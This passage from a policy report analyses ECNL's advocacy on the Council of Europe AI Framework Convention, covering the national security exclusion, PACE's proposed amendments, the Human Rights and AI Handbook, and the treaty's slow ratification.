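Under ECNL's clause, the treaty would also apply to the intelligence service. The government could keep the watchlist secret and delay telling the demonstrator anything, if a law allowed this and it was necessary and proportionate. It would struggle to justify not keeping records or not assessing how often the software mistakes one face for another. The records and assessments wouldn't have to be public, and an inspector with security clearance could read them.

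Under the adopted text, the government can decline to apply the treaty to the service's use of the system. The demonstrator would still have her rights to privacy and peaceful assembly under the ECHR, and a court would have to decide whether the surveillance was lawful, necessary and proportionate. But the treaty would then not require the records and error tests that would help her make her case. If the same thing happened in Canada, she would have to rely on Canadian law and the ICCPR.

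ECNL's clause would not guarantee that she won. Babická and Giacomin acknowledge that the European Court of Human Rights has been inconsistent in how much latitude it gives governments on national security.

The adopted text also makes it hard to separate excluded activities from covered ones. The exclusion depends on an activity's purpose, not on who carries it out, so it covers a search that police officers run for the intelligence service. If one search looks for both robbers and suspected agents, the phrase "only if and insofar" suggests that the treaty applies to only part of it. The government would be the first to decide which part, probably in secret.

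### Welfare software as a state secret

Some evidence supports ECNL's fear that governments will stretch the term "national security". *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026), an article by two ECNL staff members, describes two disputes over software that had no obvious connection to espionage or terrorism.

In 2017 Spain introduced BOSCO, a system that decides who receives help with electricity bills. The civil society organisation Civio asked for the system's source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing national security. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification and ordered the government to provide access to the code.

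Serbia passed a law in 2021 that brought algorithmic decisions into its social services. Critics said the system could discriminate against vulnerable groups such as the Roma. After a series of complaints, the equality commissioner asked for access to the algorithm, and the government again refused on national security grounds.

Neither case arose under the Framework Convention, and neither government was using an exclusion like Article 3(2). They argued that code should stay secret, which is a narrower claim than saying that a whole law does not apply. Under the treaty, a government would struggle to argue that paying electricity subsidies is an activity "related to the protection of its national security interests", even if publishing the code might create a security risk. The cases do show how readily officials use the security argument, and that it took Civio seven years to defeat it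 in court.

Most of the article's other examples are warnings about what governments might do. Hungary has used facial recognition against protesters but, according to Prabu and Wisniak, had not invoked national security to justify it. France did not invoke it either for the AI cameras it authorised for the 2024 Olympics. French intelligence law is a more relevant example. Since 2015, it has allowed algorithms to search communications metadata for signs of terrorism, and a 2024 law extended this to foreign interference.

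Prabu and Wisniak want courts to hold governments to the limits that the EU's Court of Justice has set. The court connects national security with threats, such as terrorism, to the essential functions of the state. In a case about the mass retention of telecommunications data, it required a threat to be "genuine and present or foreseeable". A subsidy for electricity bills would be unlikely to meet that standard. But the rulings concern communications data, and Prabu and Wisniak leave open whether the rulings extend to AI systems. The rulings also do not bind countries outside the EU, including Serbia.

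## What did ECNL's work change?

The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention without the changes ECNL wanted on private companies and national security, and the treaty has not yet taken effect. ECNL's influence is easier to see in a handbook on human rights and AI that a Council committee adopted in November 2025. The handbook, which is not binding, explains how human rights law limits the use of AI by police and intelligence services.

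### The last attempt to amend the draft

The CAI sent its finished draft to the Committee of Ministers on 15 March 2024. The ministers needed PACE's opinion before they could adopt it, and PACE had about a month to give one. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian, prepared the opinion as rapporteur. She had attended several CAI plenaries but, like ECNL, was not admitted to the drafting group. In her report of 16 April, she complained that the group had settled the treaty's scope at the last moment and left the plenary no time for a meaningful debate.

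The Conference of INGOs asked her for three changes:

1. A limitation clause should replace the blanket exemption for national security, as the Conference had argued in September 2023.
2. Health and the environment should return to the list of principles, or at least appear in the rules on risk management.
3. "Ensure" should replace "seek to ensure" in the key provisions.

The list left out private companies, the subject of ECNL's other main objection. The Conference may have considered that question settled, as Ævarsdóttir did. She would have preferred equal rules for the public and private sectors, but thought it unrealistic to expect states to reopen a compromise they had just reached. In her draft opinion, she regretted the "significant loophole" and called on member states to apply Chapters II to VI to companies when they ratified, but she proposed no amendment on this.

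She was less willing to compromise on national security, writing that she could have accepted a conditional opt-out for companies but not a full exemption for security. Her amendment would have let a Party restrict the treaty's provisions only where this was "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests" and consistent with international law. She also wanted to delete the separate exclusion of defence. She noted that governments would have to report on how they dealt with private companies, but not on how they used the security exclusion.

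Ævarsdóttir pointed to a precedent in the Council's modernised data protection convention, which covers national security and allows exceptions. However, the 2018 protocol containing those changes had still not entered into force in late 2025, which weakens the precedent.

The draft opinion also proposed an article on health and the environment. It did not change the phrase "seek to ensure", although Ævarsdóttir agreed that it could make the treaty harder to enforce. PACE approved the opinion unanimously, so parliamentarians from across Europe had endorsed two of the Conference's three requests. How much the Conference contributed is uncertain, because Ævarsdóttir based her amendments partly on outside proposals and partly on suggestions she had already made to the CAI.

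Other officials had raised similar objections. On 13 March, the Council's Commissioner for Human Rights asked that any exemption be necessary, proportionate and based on law. According to ECNL, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and a UN-backed special rapporteur on environmental defenders echoed the parliamentary amendments.

The ministers did not have to follow PACE's opinion, and on 17 May they adopted the treaty without these changes. The amendment on national security had little chance because pressure for the exclusion had come mainly from EU governments, which hold 27 of the 46 seats on the Committee of Ministers.

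### ECNL's verdict of June 2024

On 6 June, ECNL wrote on behalf of the Conference that it would not "celebrate an (empty) eggshell". It repeated its objections on national security and companies, and added that the treaty had no principle on health and the environment and described many of the states' duties imprecisely.

The drafts of January and December 2023 contained a provision on health and the environment. The final text mentions health and the environment in its preamble, which creates no duties, and environmental implications in its article on public consultation. The explanatory report allows risk assessments to take the environment into account. A government may therefore consider an AI data centre's water use, but the treaty's rules on risk assessment do not require it to.

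The text also supports ECNL's complaint about imprecise wording. The Council of Europe's March 2024 version uses "seek to ensure" in the articles on democratic institutions, notice to people using AI, harmful impacts and public consultation. Suppose a benefits office runs a chatbot that never discloses that it is a machine. The government would have failed if it had to "ensure" notice, but since it must only "seek to ensure" notice, it could answer that it had issued instructions and the office had ignored them.

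The problem is less serious for the central duty in Article 4, which requires measures "to ensure" that AI activities respect existing human rights obligations. Ævarsdóttir saw no reason for the weaker wording in Article 5, on democratic institutions, and argued that both articles should be read in light of the treaty's purpose. That reading is sensible, but governments could have avoided the argument by using the same verb in both articles.

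### The other demands of July 2023

The treaty met some of the other demands that ECNL and its allies had made in their July 2023 letter, at least for public uses of AI outside national security and defence.

| Demand | What the treaty requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory impact assessments | Measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks (Article 16) | Partly met |
| Public access to the assessments | Documentation of risks and impacts, but no publication (Article 16) | Refused |
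| Clear criteria for bans | Each Party considers whether to ban or otherwise restrict uses it finds incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Article 16) | Refused |
| Effective redress | Accessible remedies, to the extent that other international obligations require them, and a way to complain (Article 14) | Partly met |
| Independent oversight | One or more effective national mechanisms to oversee compliance (Article 26) | Met in principle |
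| Means of enforcement | Reports to a Conference of the Parties, which can make non-binding recommendations (Articles 23 and 24) | Partly met |

The result on bans is the most disappointing for ECNL. Article 16 lets each government decide for itself what is incompatible with human rights, so one could ban a predictive policing system while another found nothing wrong with the same system, and both would have complied. Ævarsdóttir proposed stronger wording, similar to earlier drafts, that would have required governments to create mechanisms for bans and other limits.

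The Council has since produced HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It gives governments more detailed guidance than Article 16 does, but they can use another method if they meet the treaty's requirements.

The result on oversight is less clear-cut. The treaty provides for the kind of body ECNL asked for, but leaves much of its design to governments. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions thought the provisions did not make oversight robust or independent enough. PACE's committee wanted Article 26 to list specific powers, including powers to investigate and to act on complaints.

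These matches do not show that ECNL was responsible for any of the provisions. Other organisations made many of the same demands, and the drafting group's papers were classified, so outsiders cannot easily trace an article to the people who asked for it. Some late changes also went against what civil society wanted. Besides the provision on health and the environment, the states removed a reference to human review of AI decisions and an article protecting whistleblowers.

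### The Handbook on Human Rights and AI

ECNL's influence on the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI* is better documented. The handbook is meant to help officials in the member states apply the ECHR, the European Social Charter and other human rights standards to AI. The Committee of Ministers had asked the Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH), an intergovernmental committee, to work on AI. According to the handbook, a CDDH drafting group met five times between September 2024 and October 2025. The Conference of INGOs took part, again with Francesca Fanucci as its expert.

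ECNL's *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* claims that the adopted handbook "included the recommendations put forward by ECNL". Readers can check this by comparing two published sets of comments with the Council of Europe's *[DRAFT] Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), the 3 November version that followed the group's last meeting.

The first set of comments, the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the [DRAFT] Handbook on human rights* (2025), dates from 3 February. The Conference called the omission of national security and law enforcement "unacceptable". Fanucci argued that the handbook should cover national security because the treaty excluded it and the ECHR did not. By 12 March, the draft had a section on law enforcement and public security, which included intelligence services, counterterrorism and surveillance.

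The Conference may only have held the group to its existing plan. According to Fanucci's own comment, both subjects had been in the original outline. One of the Conference's members, the Communion of Protestant Churches in Europe, also wondered whether the group had already planned to cover missing topics in chapters it had not yet sent out.

Smaller changes are better evidence of influence. The second set, the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the [DRAFT] Handbook on human rights* (2025) of 28 March, shows how the text had developed and what the Conference still wanted. Several of its requests from the two rounds appear in the November version:

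- The introduction points out that the ECHR also applies in areas the Framework Convention does not cover. The Conference had proposed a sentence to this effect in February.
- The passage on protecting people from private companies mentions public-private partnerships and procurement, as Fanucci had asked.
- In the section on predictive policing, the suspicion behind an arrest must rest on facts "directly linked to a criminal activity". The Conference had supplied those words.
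- The statement that states' positive obligations are "a duty of conduct, not result" is gone. Fanucci had warned that governments might think it was enough to adopt measures without checking whether they worked.

Czechia deserves part of the credit for another change. The first draft listed national security among the treaty's exclusions without mentioning human rights. The Czech government warned that this could give the "false impression" that public authorities could do as they liked, although the exclusion left their human rights duties intact. It wanted the handbook to state that national security activities must comply with the ECHR and other international obligations. The Conference asked for a condition about human rights law in the treaty itself, and the November text includes one. Czechia was probably harder to ignore than the Conference because it was a member of the committee.

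Other governments pushed for weaker wording. In the March draft, positive obligations "require" states to assess whether AI might harm human rights, and to pass legislation or take other measures against the risks. The Conference wanted the response to address potential harms "effectively", while the United Kingdom wanted to replace "require" with "may require". The November version includes both edits, but it also limits the assessment to cases "where necessary" and no longer mentions legislation, so the sentence is weaker overall despite including the adverb ECNL wanted.

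The result on bulk interception, the large-scale collection of communications, was also mixed. The March draft stated that the ECHR does not prohibit it for protecting national security. Fanucci called this "draconian and imprecise", because a court would have to judge each case and might find some programmes disproportionate. The November text omits this statement, but also the additional safeguards the March draft listed for bulk interception, such as independent supervision and limits on how long the data can be kept. It keeps a shorter list of safeguards for intercepting communications in criminal investigations.

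Two larger requests failed. The Conference proposed a chapter on the environment, covering subjects such as carbon emissions, water use, mining and electronic waste, but the November text does not include one. Fanucci also asked for more on remedies in law enforcement and security, including giving judges and people bringing claims access to risk and impact assessments, but that passage still consisted of one sentence and an unfinished link to another section.

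The second failure matters more for national security, where people seldom have the records and test results they need to prove their case. The handbook discusses remedies in general terms elsewhere, but its security section does not explain how someone would get that evidence.

ECNL's claim is therefore true of many, but not all, of its recommendations. The handbook does give ECNL an official text on AI in intelligence work, which the treaty did not. The handbook explains, drawing on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary to safeguard democratic institutions. A judge who approves a security service's actions without genuinely checking the facts does not provide adequate supervision. Live facial recognition needs particularly strong safeguards, and using it to identify peaceful protesters may violate their rights.

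The handbook does not bind states, however. The rules on surveillance bind governments through the ECHR and would do so without the handbook. The handbook is also addressed only to Council of Europe member states, so it does not provide the safeguards ECNL wanted for countries such as Canada and Japan.

ECNL now plans to help civil society groups, national human rights institutions, local authorities and technology companies apply the guidance. Its value will depend largely on whether officials use it when they buy and run AI systems, and whether oversight bodies ask them about it.

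### A treaty that is not yet in force

By October 2026, the Framework Convention had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

Until then, governments do not have to carry out the treaty's duties or report on their progress. The Conference of the Parties, which is supposed to review how the treaty works, cannot start work either. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for stronger rules on companies and national security, still hoped the Conference could play a crucial role. He noted that similar committees had helped turn the conventions on cybercrime and data protection into global standards.

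ECNL's place in that work is uncertain. The treaty provides for cooperation with "relevant stakeholders", including public hearings where appropriate, and the explanatory report includes NGOs among those stakeholders. But Ævarsdóttir regretted that neither text expressly allowed stakeholders to attend meetings of the Conference of the Parties as observers. In June 2024, ECNL promised to monitor how states sign, ratify and apply the treaty. If it wants to observe the Conference's meetings, it may first have to persuade governments to admit it.
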